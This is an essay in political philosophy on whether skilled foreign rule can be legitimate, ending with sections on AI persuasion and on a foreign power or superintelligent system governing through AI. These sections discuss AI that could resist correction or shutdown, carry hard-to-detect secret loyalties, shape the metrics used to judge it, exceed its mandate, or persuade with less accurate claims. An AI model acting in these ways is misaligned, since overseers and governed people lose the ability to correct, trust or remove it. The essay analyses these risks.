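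Mill could reply that work and family life seldom require people to weigh the interests of strangers who disagree with them. This is partly true, but trade unions, churches and charities often do require it, and a tolerant outsider could leave these groups alone. So the objection seems right about individuals. There is little reason to think that a people under a good foreign ruler would become dull and selfish, as Mill feared.

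A narrower version of Mill's argument, about what people can do together, still holds. A country needs some citizens who have run ministries, led parties and commanded soldiers, even if most people never do. If outsiders fill all the senior posts, a country may have plenty of good engineers and devoted parents but nobody ready to take over. The Bosnian politicians' habit of leaving hard decisions to the High Representative is a different problem, because those politicians may have been able to make the decisions themselves.

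The Belgian Congo shows how serious the loss can be. It had one of the higher rates of primary schooling in colonial Africa, but Belgians kept nearly all the senior posts. At independence in June 1960 it had at most a few dozen university graduates, and its army had no African officers. Soldiers mutinied within a week, and the new government soon lost control of much of the country. Belgium made matters worse by sending troops and helping the rich province of Katanga break away, so inexperience was not the only cause.

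In India, by contrast, Indians held roughly half the posts in the senior civil service by 1947, and the administration kept working through the violence of partition. The British had resisted appointing Indians for decades, often arguing that British officials would do the work better. Even if they had been right, a foreign government that waits for local people to match its own officials may wait forever, because local people can learn much of the work only by doing it.

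## France governing Libya justly: objections that do not depend on results

A foreign government could avoid what happened in the Congo by training local people, giving them senior posts and letting them vote. Stilz imagines such a government. In 2011 Libyans rebelled against their dictator, Muammar Gaddafi, and France helped the rebels from the air. In Stilz's thought experiment, France overthrows Gaddafi itself, then occupies and annexes Libya, much as it annexed Algeria in 1830. It governs Libya justly and gives Libyans the same rights as other French citizens, including the vote. Stilz thinks Libyans would still have a claim to govern themselves.

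Anyone who objects to foreign rule only because it is unjust will struggle to object here, since France governs Libya justly and Gaddafi did not. Those who object only because colonial subjects had no vote will struggle too. They cannot even complain that France destroyed a self-governing state, because although Libya had an assembly under Gaddafi, political parties were illegal and he held the real power.

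A democrat might reply that the annexation itself was undemocratic. So Stilz imagines a joint referendum of France and Libya in which the French majority approves the annexation. Everybody has an equal vote, yet the result still seems wrong to her because Libya had no separate say. This complaint is on behalf of a group, and an individual's right to vote cannot support it, because that right does not determine who else should vote.

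Libyans would be about 6 million people in a country of 72 million. Stilz points out that a single vote almost never decides anything in either country, so an individual Libyan would lose very little power by joining France. But Libyans as a group would shrink from the whole electorate to about a twelfth of it, and the rest could outvote them on anything, including whether Libya stayed French.

### Takers, makers and affirmation

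Stilz explains what is wrong through her distinction between the takers and makers of institutions. A just France could supply the courts, police and clinics that Libyans need as takers, but as makers they also want to run these institutions together. She compares this to her own job, where she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled their joint decision, even if he appointed the candidate she preferred.

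She therefore sets two conditions for a state's rule over a population to be legitimate:

1. Minimal justice. The state protects basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions.
2. Affirmation. Citizens by and large accept their political cooperation as a shared undertaking that they value, and they do so under those minimally just conditions.

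Affirmation does not require every citizen's consent, or much political activity. Someone who cannot name most of the ministers may still pay taxes willingly and be upset if a neighbouring country took over. Stilz contrasts such people with Albert Einstein, who reportedly compared his allegiance to a state with his relationship to a life insurance company. Someone with that attitude would not mind an equally just foreign ruler. Stilz admits that if most people were like Einstein, the objection to a reformed empire would be much weaker, but she expects most would protest.

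She gives two reasons why affirmation matters. The first is instrumental, since rulers whom people do not accept have to use more force. A skilful outsider might partly overcome this by keeping order with little violence. The second is that an institution people willingly sustain is something they have made together, which gives it a value for them that a better-run replacement, such as competent French rule in Libya, would not have.

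Competence does matter to Stilz's first condition. Libya after 2011 had rival governments and years of civil war, so a defender of annexation could say France would at least have kept people safe. Stilz gives minimal justice priority when it conflicts with affirmation. If a people cannot yet sustain a government that protects basic rights, she allows foreign rule to be "provisionally legitimate" while they develop the capacity. But she would not let the foreign ruler judge whether they have that capacity, and she would prefer an impartial international body to run the transition. On her view, France might have had grounds to stay for a time, but not to annex the country. Bosnia shows how long such a transition can last even when the governments in charge say they want it to end.

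Stilz also accepts that a people's claim is weaker when its only complaint is that it does not affirm its state. If the state treats the people justly and lets them vote, their claim may not be strong enough to justify imposing very heavy burdens on others.

### How far affirmation can support a right to leave

If people may leave a just state because they do not affirm it, any group that lives close together, whether or not it is a colony, could stop affirming its state and claim a new one. Miller argues in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination* that this makes legitimacy a matter of choice and could break states into ever smaller pieces.

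Stilz partly guards against this. She requires that the alienation be persistent and that the group have representative institutions, be able to build a just state, and protect minorities on its territory. These conditions would exclude a village that wants to avoid taxes, but probably not a rich province that has wanted to avoid them for thirty years.

Miller thinks the theory leaves out political identity. Irish voters elected members of the British Parliament before 1922, but they widely thought of themselves as Irish and not British, and he thinks this identity justified their claim. He doubts that they or other separatists needed distinctive political values. Norwegians and Swedes probably had much the same values when they separated in 1905. If Miller is right, an outsider could copy a people's values perfectly and govern well by them without meeting the objection. Libyans would want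 to govern themselves as Libyans even if France passed exactly the laws they would have passed.

Identity helps explain why Libyans might have rejected French rule in 2011, when Gaddafi had left them no free state to affirm. But identities change, sometimes because a government has tried to change them, so Miller's account also has to cover the case where an outside government succeeds in making Libyans feel French.

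### Kindly masters

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere with her, but he could whenever he liked, and nobody would stop him. Pettit thinks she is unfree because freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her. A more competent master would not make her free, because even if he learned to give her exactly what she needs, she would still depend on his continuing to want to.

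The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that unused power makes people less free only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. Likelihood does explain much of the worry. Suppose a good ruler has a 2 per cent chance of turning bad in any given year. The chance of fifty good years in a row is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 per cent

A pure instrumentalist would want protection against the chance that the ruler turns bad. The non-instrumental part of Pettit's objection is what remains if that chance is zero. Some people think the slave would still have a complaint about her position, while others cannot see what it would be.

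It is less obvious that France would dominate Libyans in the thought experiment, because Libyans would have votes, courts and a free press. A Libyan would have as much control over an ordinary law as a voter in Lyon. But the French majority would decide whether Libya could leave, and a large enough majority might also repeal the laws that protected Libyans as a group. France could give up this power by giving Libyans a right to leave that the rest of France could not take back. If Libyans could use that right in practice, they would have final control over who ruled them, and France would no longer be an outsider in the sense used here.

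Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, also compares a benign colonial ruler to a benevolent slave-master, and thinks both do wrong however well they behave. His reason is that a political community can act as a group when its members do things such as voting, paying taxes and cooperating with officials, but it governs itself only if its decisions come from its members alone.

Renzo compares colonial rule to hypnosis. A hypnotised person still acts, but the hypnotist has made at least part of the decision. Likewise, a colony may keep its own officials and pass its own laws, but those laws partly or wholly express the will of the colonial power. Good results are no defence, since a hypnotist who makes someone save money and eat vegetables has still taken over her decisions. Renzo also thinks it is no defence that a local tyrant ruled before, since a second hypnotist who takes control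 from the first also wrongs the victim.

Renzo distinguishes colonial rule from pressure. A weaker country that signs a trade agreement because a powerful one threatens it has still chosen to give in, just as a bank clerk chooses to open the safe when a robber threatens her children. Colonial rulers instead claim legal authority to make the decision themselves. On this account, using gunboats to force China to accept low tariffs wronged it but did not make it a colony.

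Renzo would not call France's Libya a colony either. He treats annexation as a separate wrong because the annexed people stop acting as a group, which he compares to putting someone in a coma. His argument about colonial rule applies better to a well-run French protectorate, where French officials could overrule a Libyan government. Bosnia's High Representative has had a similar power, though under a treaty that Bosnia's leaders signed.

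The comparison with slavery is not exact. A master can decide where a slave lives and whether she keeps her children, whereas a benign colonial ruler leaves such choices to each person and takes over only the decisions that people make together. Renzo offers a closer comparison, in which a stranger forces a couple to raise their children the way the husband already wanted. He thinks the stranger has wronged the husband too, because the husband wanted to decide with his wife.

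This seems right about a couple, who chose each other, but most citizens did not choose their compatriots. Renzo accepts part of this point. He says French citizens with no commitment to making decisions with their compatriots would not suffer the distinctive wrong of colonialism if France were colonised. So his argument, like Stilz's, depends on how many people care about governing together.

### The case for judging foreign rule by its justice

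Allen Buchanan's theory lets a state rule if it protects basic rights, so it would give Libyans no claim against a just France. Buchanan adds that a new ruler must not have unjustly destroyed a legitimate state. France would probably meet this condition too, because Gaddafi's government did not protect basic rights.

Miller reports that Buchanan recognises a group's right to secede if the state has persistently violated basic human rights on a large scale, unjustly taken a legitimate state's territory, or seriously and persistently broken an agreement to give the group autonomy. Buchanan considered extending the right to groups that always lose votes on fundamental questions of value, but people would disagree about which questions are fundamental.

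This strictness makes more sense given that Buchanan is asking what international law should recognise. Governments can agree that a massacre happened far more easily than that a minority feels alienated. A law that let every alienated region leave might also encourage leaders to stir up alienation. As Miller notes, Buchanan concedes that some lesser injustices might give a group a moral right to try to secede, even if the law should not recognise it. So one could accept Buchanan's rules as law and still think that Libyans had a moral complaint.

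Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, rejects even the moral complaint. As a cosmopolitan, he thinks our moral duties do not stop at borders. He regards colonial projects as among the worst things people have done to each other, and says none has come close to being just. But he thinks they were wrong because of their effects, such as massacre, slavery and famine, so in his view a colonial government without bad effects would not be wrong.

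Weltman imagines that, during a famine in Afghanistan, a group of Afghans claims part of Colorado to grow food and keep from starving. They set up a peaceful democratic government there, which respects everybody's rights and distributes wealth fairly. Weltman thinks the Coloradans might not have the kind of complaint that the subjects of real empires had.

The example is persuasive partly because the Afghans would otherwise starve. Someone may break into a cabin to survive a blizzard, but the owner still has a right to the cabin and can ask for repairs afterwards. Similarly, the Coloradans could have a claim to govern themselves that is outweighed by the Afghans' hunger. A defender of self-government could add that if the Coloradans have no such claim, it is hard to see why the Afghans should give up control once the famine ends.

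Weltman offers a better test, which leaves out the emergency. He imagines Canada annexing the United States without bloodshed and bringing universal health care and better gun laws. He says we could have no objection in principle. Many readers, including some who would like the health care, will object anyway.

Weltman also argues that Stilz is closer to his position than she appears, because she permits temporary foreign rule where a people cannot yet govern itself decently. This is a fair point against anyone who says colonial rule is wrong in every possible case. But Stilz would require France to leave once Libyans could run a decent government they affirmed, provided separation was not too burdensome. Weltman would see no need for France to leave if it governed just as well as they would.

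### Intuitions formed by unjust empires

Weltman thinks people object to benign colonialism because every empire they know of was brutal, which makes them feel that colonialism must be wrong in itself. He argues that if we could set those feelings aside, we should not be surprised if what remained was harmless.

Stilz's argument is open to this charge, since she addresses it to people who already think benevolent colonialism is wrong. Her example also has France governing in North Africa again and mentions the annexation of Algeria. Readers who know about the Algerian war may find it hard to imagine the just French government she describes, and may be objecting to France's actual rule in Algeria instead.

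One way to test the charge is to look for the same reaction where the ruler was not brutal. Norway shared a king with Sweden until 1905. It had its own constitution and parliament, and Sweden had not terrorised or plundered it. Yet when Norwegian men voted on ending the union that August, 368,208 were in favour and 184 against. They had grievances, especially over Sweden's control of foreign policy, but nothing like those of the Congolese. The vote shows that people can strongly want to govern themselves without a history of atrocity. It does not prove that Sweden wronged Norway, since people can want things they have no right to.

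The cases of the dean and the couple are slightly better evidence, because they involve no empire and many people still think the interference is wrong. They suggest that people value deciding together in its own right. They are weaker evidence about how much deciding together matters when the stakes are high, since no lives depend on whom a philosophy department hires.

Weltman points out that opponents of empire have often based their case on its effects. His example is the Indian National Congress, which demanded complete independence in 1930 and wrote at length about economic ruin and repression. But in the passage he quotes, the Congress also accuses Britain of depriving Indians of their freedom, and adds exploitation as a further charge. It apparently saw no need to choose between arguments about the effects of British rule and arguments that don't depend on them.

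Experience has probably taught people to distrust powerful countries that promise to rule kindly, and a defender of the common intuition could appeal to this. That experience is a good reason to reject such promises in practice, but it is an instrumental reason, so it does not support the intuition in the thought experiment, where France keeps its promise.

### Hawaii's vote on statehood

An outsider could try to meet Stilz's second condition by winning affirmation. Stilz thinks the United States did this in Hawaii. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. But the planters lost their political power, and discrimination gradually declined. Stilz says that 93 per cent of the population voted for statehood in 1954. She concludes that any reason to restore Hawaii's independence had lapsed.

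The vote actually took place in June 1959. The figure of 93 per cent is about right for those who voted, but only around 140,000 people did, out of a population of more than 600,000 that included many children. More importantly, the ballot asked whether Hawaii should immediately become a state. A no vote meant remaining a territory, and independence was not an option.

This makes the result poor evidence of affirmation. People in the territory could not vote for president and had no voting member of Congress, so even someone who would have preferred independence had good reason to choose statehood. In a 1993 resolution, Congress apologised for the American part in the overthrow and stated that Native Hawaiians had never directly given up their claim to sovereignty, either through their monarchy or in a referendum.

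The electorate had changed too. In 1897, when there were about 40,000 Native Hawaiians, more than 21,000 people signed a petition against annexation. By 1959, after decades of immigration from Asia and the American mainland, Native Hawaiians were less than a fifth of the population. Most of the newer residents had done nothing wrong, and their wishes counted as well. But a vote that an outsider wins after the population has changed may not show that the people it annexed have come to accept its rule.

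Hawaiians might well have chosen statehood over independence, since there was no large independence movement in 1959. Stilz could use the example to support the more modest conclusion that conquered people and their descendants can come to value the state that conquered them. It is hard to tell when this has happened, but she suggests looking for persistent majorities in a series of well-supervised votes with high turnout.

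New Caledonia, the French territory that Patten discusses, has come closer to this. France offered independence in three referendums and restricted the vote mainly to long-term residents. About 57 per cent voted against independence in 2018 and 53 per cent in 2020, with high turnout both times. In 2021 the figure was 97 per cent, but most supporters of independence boycotted the vote. The first two results are more informative than Hawaii's because voters had a real alternative. They are also a problem for Stilz's account of affirmation, which seems to need a wide majority that neither French rule nor independence had.

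### Affirmation produced by persuasion

A competent outsider might win such votes honestly. Stilz expects people generally to come to affirm a just state over time, so fifty years of good French government might give France a claim to Libya that it did not have at the start. France could then overcome her objection by governing well enough to change what Libyans want. This is uncomfortable because it rewards a country for an annexation that was wrong when it happened. But without some such allowance, nearly every state would be illegitimate under her theory, since nearly all began partly in conquest.

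Stilz requires affirmation to be authentic, so people must have freedom of speech, conscience and association, and their support must not come from coercion or manipulation. Renzo describes how France broke this condition in its African colonies. In nineteenth-century Senegal, it offered political rights to people who adopted French customs and beliefs. In Algeria during the war of independence, according to the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, prisoners had to repeat for hours that they were French and did not belong to the nationalist movement. Renzo thinks that giving a vote to people treated this way strengthens the ruler's control, because the ruler has shaped the choice they make.

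AI could let an outsider shape opinion without threatening anyone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

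The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far persuaders in the first experiment moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's extra effect (points) |
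| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap to about 4 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Suppose 80 per cent of Libyans opposed staying in France and these rates applied to them. If no supporter changed sides, support after the conversations would be

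20 + 0.48 × 80 = 58 per cent with AI

20 + 0.34 × 80 = 47 per cent with the best human persuaders

France would win the referendum only if it used AI. A real campaign would almost certainly do much worse. The people in the experiments had agreed to take part, and they gave their ratings right after conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A small change of mind could also turn mild opposition to a policy into support, and loyalty to a country is probably much harder to change than an opinion about a policy. But a government could talk to each citizen repeatedly for years.

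Whether this affirmation would count depends on how the AI won it. Governments and parties have always tried to persuade people, and Stilz does not require citizens to reach their opinions alone. If an AI truthfully explains that union brings better hospitals, and a Libyan who can hear the other side comes to agree, her agreement seems to count as much as if she had read the same facts in a newspaper.

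In the experiments, AI's advantage seems to have come from giving people more information faster. It wrote 294 words per reply on average and began replying in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A fast flow of information engages people's reasoning, as Renzo's hypnotist does not, but it can also leave them with more claims than they have time to check. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), several of the same researchers found that methods which made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. If false claims won the vote, the result would be weak evidence of what Libyans would affirm if they knew the truth.

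It also matters whether opponents of French rule could answer with AI of similar quality and the same access to voters. If they could, the campaign might be no less free than an ordinary one, and perhaps better informed. If only France had such AI, Libyans could have every freedom that Stilz lists and still hear one side argued far better than the other. Her conditions protect people's right to form and express their own opinions, but they do not require the two sides to be similarly persuasive. She could add that requirement, but it would be hard to apply, because campaigns in ordinary elections are not equally good either.

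Later votes would give Libyans some protection, because they could reverse a decision they regretted if independence was on the ballot again and France did not control most of what they heard between votes. But France could use the same AI before every vote. France might then keep winning for decades, and neither the French nor the Libyans could easily tell whether Libyans had come to value the union or France had just kept persuading them.

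## A foreign power with far more capable AI

Suppose a foreign state or company has AI far more capable than anything a small country could build or buy, and uses it to take over that country's government. Its systems forecast harvests and epidemics, draft laws and budgets, and advise every district office. They do this better than any government the country's people could form. Human officials abroad direct the systems and can change their instructions, and the people they rule have no way to remove those officials.

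This outsider is about as skilful as Mill's superhuman despot, but the case leaves open what the foreign officials want. Mill, by contrast, supposed that his despot was good, and Stilz supposed that her France was just.

### What AI systems could do by 2026

No country has handed its government to AI, so the evidence about AI's ability to govern is indirect. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, report that AI systems' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.9 per cent in 2021 to 84.3 per cent in 2023. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. Given this progress, it would be unwise to assume that AI will not acquire administrative skill.

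Still, a mathematics score does not measure the ability to govern. Mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is right, and nobody loses their livelihood as a result. A budget helps some people at the expense of others, its effects take years to appear, and people change their behaviour in response to it.

Even in office work, AI does not help with everything. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 750 management consultants, in which those who had AI completed about 12 per cent more tasks and the quality of their work was over 40 per cent higher. But AI could make their work worse on tasks beyond its abilities. Later systems can handle more tasks, but officials would still need to know the systems' limits.

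Governments may also fail to use good advice. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested a fraud-detection system. The system correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. An outsider that ran the whole department might do better, which is a reason to give it command rather than just an advisory role.

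An AI system can be skilled without being reliable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that nobody has yet shown how to make an AI system accept correction and shutdown once it is capable enough to resist them. That is a serious problem for a system meant to carry out the law. Engineers may well fix it, so it is better evidence about what a foreign power could safely promise in 2026 than in 2040.

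### AI that obeys the foreign power

If engineers do fix it, AI will do what its owners want. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) assumes that engineers will succeed, and that AI will follow the intent of its instructions and report honestly on what it has done. The essay warns that even this would not guarantee good effects.

Suppose a foreign administration wants to flood a valley, and its AI can predict the smallest payment each family would accept to leave. The officials could use the predictions to find families who need more help, or to pay every family as little as possible. The system would work equally well for either purpose, so its accuracy is no evidence of which one the officials have.

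AI could also remove a protection that people under foreign rule have usually had. Empires needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people objected. During the Bengal famine, Leo Amery argued in the war cabinet for sending food, and Ian Stephens found a way around the censors. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, or give it secret loyalties that would be hard to detect. An administration staffed by such AI would include objectors like Amery only if its designers wanted them.

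The people governed by a foreign power might want a guarantee against harm, and the power could offer one by training its AI to refuse any order that harmed them. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI far beyond human ability), considers AI of this kind as a way to protect civil liberties. The essay points out a serious drawback, that an AI that won't let anyone change its purpose also won't let anyone correct a mistake in that purpose. If the designers keep a way to correct it, they can also use that to withdraw the guarantee.

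### Rulers who no longer need the people

AI could also change what the officials want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States have built schools and extended political rights partly to get them. If AI does most of the work, it will also produce most of the tax revenue. If it runs the police and the army, the government will no longer depend on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

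Kulveit and colleagues were writing about people's own governments, but colonial rulers also depended on the people they ruled. Most soldiers, clerks and taxpayers in British India were Indian. In 1920 Gandhi began asking Indians to leave government schools, courts and offices and to stop buying foreign cloth. This could put pressure on the British only because they needed Indians to cooperate. A foreign power with capable AI could run the offices without local staff.

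Kulveit and colleagues offer as a precedent the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. Qatar, for example, provides its citizens with good public services and doesn't tax their salaries, but they have little power over their rulers. They elected most of their legislature for the first time in 2021, and Qatar abolished those elections in 2024. This precedent suggests that rulers who don't need people's taxes may provide services while denying them a say in government, but it doesn't show that such rulers will let people starve.

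Norway is a more hopeful example, since it has remained democratic despite large oil revenues. But Norwegians had secure elections long before they found oil, and they still pay high taxes. People under a foreign power would start without secure elections.

A difficulty with the argument from need is that being useful to a ruler protects people only if they can refuse, as Gandhi's followers could to some extent. King Leopold needed the Congolese to collect rubber, and slave owners needed slaves, but being needed did not protect people who could not refuse. For them, a ruler who no longer needs their labour might even be an improvement, because he has one less reason to mistreat them. The argument is strongest for people who now have some bargaining power and would lose it.

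Payments from the foreign power would not restore that bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a government hands out wealth produced by AI, people come to depend on the government while it no longer depends on them. *Position* (2026), which supports a "token tax" on AI, argues that states must pass such laws before they lose their reasons to. The point about timing seems right, and it also applies to a people negotiating with a foreign power, who will get the best terms while the power still wants something from them. The tax itself may not help much with incentives, though, because its revenue would not come from citizens' work either.

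### Whether secure power makes rulers kinder

Some people expect AI to improve rulers' motives. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, a 2026 debate on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies". He thinks rulers have behaved badly mostly because they were competing with rivals and feared losing. A ruler with obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear. He could learn the truth about anything by asking, and he could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, so he expects that most such rulers would treat people well and become better over time.

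Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible result at 1 to 10 per cent under the people most likely to gain such power, though he says he is very unsure. He would prefer that nobody built AI of this kind yet. He accepts a single ruler mainly because he thinks giving such AI to everyone would be more dangerous.

His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, answers with Leopold, who was good to the Belgians while he was brutalising the Congolese. Leopold ruled both, so his character cannot explain the difference in treatment. cousin_it thinks the difference in power does. The example is good, but greed for rubber could also explain the brutality, and a ruler with superintelligence would not need rubber. cousin_it's other example meets this objection, because the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour and still drove them off their land. An AI power might not need land as badly, but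 it would need some for data centres and power stations.

The two writers also disagree about whether AI would give rulers honest advice. Herd's argument relies on an honest AI adviser, whereas cousin_it thinks rulers have always wanted yes-men and will ask for a yes-man AI. Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticising a disastrous policy, even though he badly needed to hear the criticism. A ruler annoyed by an AI adviser could simply change its settings.

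Bosnia's High Representatives are a test of Herd's view because they came fairly close to his conditions. They had little to fear from Bosnians, nothing to gain by robbing them, and plenty of expert advice available. They generally meant well, as Herd would predict, but they also dismissed a moderate mayor and blocked a court ruling that would have opened such dismissals to challenge. Herd could reply that they had no superintelligence to consult. However, the mistakes did not come from ignorance alone, since the office went ahead with its plan for the judges after the Council of Europe had objected.

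Foreign aid is another rough test, because rich countries have little to fear from the poorest ones and can help them cheaply. For years they have given, on average, about a third of 1 per cent of their national income. This partly supports Herd, since it is more than nothing. If AI made the rich countries ten times richer, the same share would be worth over 3 per cent of their present income. But donors have been slow to act on good famine warnings, and the people who relied on American aid could do nothing when the US government froze it in 2025.

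The biggest weakness in applying Herd's argument to a foreign state is that the state would probably have rivals, and Herd thinks competition makes rulers worse. A power racing another for chips, energy and military advantage will be short of resources however rich it is, and will have a reason to take them from people who cannot resist. Unlike one person who can reflect in safety for centuries, a foreign state also changes leaders, and each new government can want something different from the last.

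If Herd is right about motives, people under the foreign power might live very well and still have no influence over their society's direction. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes losing the means to build a good life from losing influence over how civilisation develops. He was writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the distinction also applies to rule by a kind foreign power.

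### How a people could check the outsider's claim

The argument so far has assumed that the outsider is skilled, but a real people would have only the outsider's word for it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether those who govern them do so legitimately. He argues that AI makes this difficult because companies keep their systems secret, the systems have too many parts for any one person to follow, and the patterns they learn can baffle even experts. Under foreign rule, the engineers and records may also be in another country, outside the jurisdiction of the people's own courts.

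Secrecy alone can prevent a check. Rost discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. It is a fairly simple statistical model, but its developer treated it as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they received warnings about its limits. The court could not make the company explain how the program worked.

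People can still learn a lot about the outsider's AI without understanding how it works. The outsider could publish forecasts of harvests, prices and building costs a year ahead, and anyone could compare them with what happened. If the forecasts were right year after year, that would be strong evidence that the outsider was good at forecasting.

It is harder to compare the outsider's government with what the people would have achieved by themselves, because once the outsider rules everywhere, there is no self-government left to observe. Iyer could compare British rule with princely rule only because of an unusual annexation policy, and the comparison came more than a century later. For a better comparison, a people could ask, for example, to keep governing a few districts chosen by lot. But the outsider would have an interest in the result and could easily spend more in the districts it ran.

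The foreign power would also collect most of the statistics. Rost argues that a far superior system could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures still captured what people cared about. Rost's argument seems too pessimistic about large and obvious harms, since parents do not need an expert to tell them that their child has died. It is more convincing about results that appear slowly, such as whether a loan was wise or schools are teaching children to think.

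A foreign power's willingness to serve the people it governs is harder to check than its skill. A power that will serve them only until it is secure may behave for twenty years just like one that will serve them forever, so a good record over those years is weak evidence of what it will do later. Inspecting the AI might help, but only if the inspectors could detect the kind of secret loyalty that Forethought worries about. The foreign power would have the best access to its own systems, so the people it governed might have to rely on it to look for faults, report them and act on them.

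A weaker country might get help from other AI. Research cited by Rost suggests that less capable AI systems can partly supervise more capable ones, and Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A people could also pay one foreign power to audit another. This would work best if the auditor gained by exposing faults, and badly if the two powers made a deal, as Britain and Japan did in 1938 over China's customs revenue.

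### Six conditions for superintelligent authority

In a paper published in April 2026, Rost considers a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent system itself holds some authority. That authority covers a limited task, and human institutions can override the system and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, and asks whether it could meet six conditions that people already apply to bodies such as central banks and courts.

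He finds problems with all six. He thinks four of the failures are structural, meaning they would remain however engineers built the system. Better institutions might fix two of those, but the other two would need new political theory.

| Condition | What it requires | Why the system fails | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding, even with full disclosure | New theory |
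| Accountability | The ruler discloses and justifies its acts and can suffer penalties | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or be sure that penalties will work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It could overcome the limits it is supposed to accept | Technical progress, though this is uncertain |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | The gap in ability gives it unchecked power | New theory |
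| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot cope | It does nearly everything better, so its task keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Its failure would not bring down the rest of government | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

The task could grow in several ways. Legislatures might give the system more work because it had done well so far. The system might exceed its mandate in an emergency and get approval afterwards. Or one problem might turn out to be connected to another. Human administrators have expanded their role in much the same way. Bosnia's High Representatives moved from keeping the peace to collecting sales tax.

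Rost's most original argument is that several checks would fail together. If a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one, so one check can make up for weakness in another. But every check on a superintelligent system depends on the overseers being able to judge what it is doing. If they cannot, all the checks fail.

Rost considers the objection that he chose democratic conditions that such a system was bound to fail. He answers that the test is fair because existing institutions do well on some of the conditions and badly on others. That answer is reasonable, but his definition of a "radical" gap in ability is more open to the objection. He calls a gap radical when it is large enough to stop the usual checks from working, so it is unsurprising that they fail. He does not say how large a gap would have to be for this to happen.

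Some of these failures would be less severe if foreign officials held the authority and only used AI. People can understand officials' motives, and existing political theory can explain what is wrong with being unable to dismiss them. But if the officials follow advice they don't understand, questioning them will reveal little. The officials may also be able to switch the system off, but the people they govern still cannot.

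A pure instrumentalist may reject the conditions of legitimacy and non-domination, since both would apply even if the results were excellent. Rost replies that instrumentalists need an independent way to tell whether the results are excellent. This is a good reply, because the people who care most about results have the greatest need to verify them.

### What the power to dismiss is worth

An instrumentalist also has to consider how long good results will last. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that self-rule scores 0.60 each year on a scale where 1 is the best possible government. Rule by the outsider scores 0.95, but after the first year it has a 2 per cent chance each year of turning bad, after which it scores 0.10 each year permanently.

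The chance that the outsider is still good in year *t* is 0.98 multiplied by itself *t* − 1 times. Adding up these chances over *n* years gives its average if nobody can remove it:

0.10 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) ÷ (0.02 × *n*)

This comes to 0.64 over 50 years, slightly better than self-rule, but 0.47 over 100 years, which is clearly worse. Outside rule is likely to go well in its first decades, so someone who judged it by those decades would recommend it.

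Now suppose that the people can dismiss the outsider after one bad year and go back to governing themselves. In an average century they would have about 43 good years under the outsider, a little under one bad year and about 56 years of self-rule:

(43.4 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 + 55.8 × 0.60) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.75

The table gives the averages over 100 years for this risk and for one ten times smaller.

| Arrangement | 2% yearly risk | 0.2% yearly risk |
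| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rule | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Outsider that nobody can remove | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Outsider that the people can dismiss | 0.75 | 0.92 |

At the lower risk, an outsider that nobody can remove does much better than self-rule, and the power to dismiss it adds only about 0.05. Such an outsider and self-rule do equally well over a century when the yearly risk is about 1.2 per cent. So someone confident that the risk was tiny would have little reason to accept this argument for self-government.

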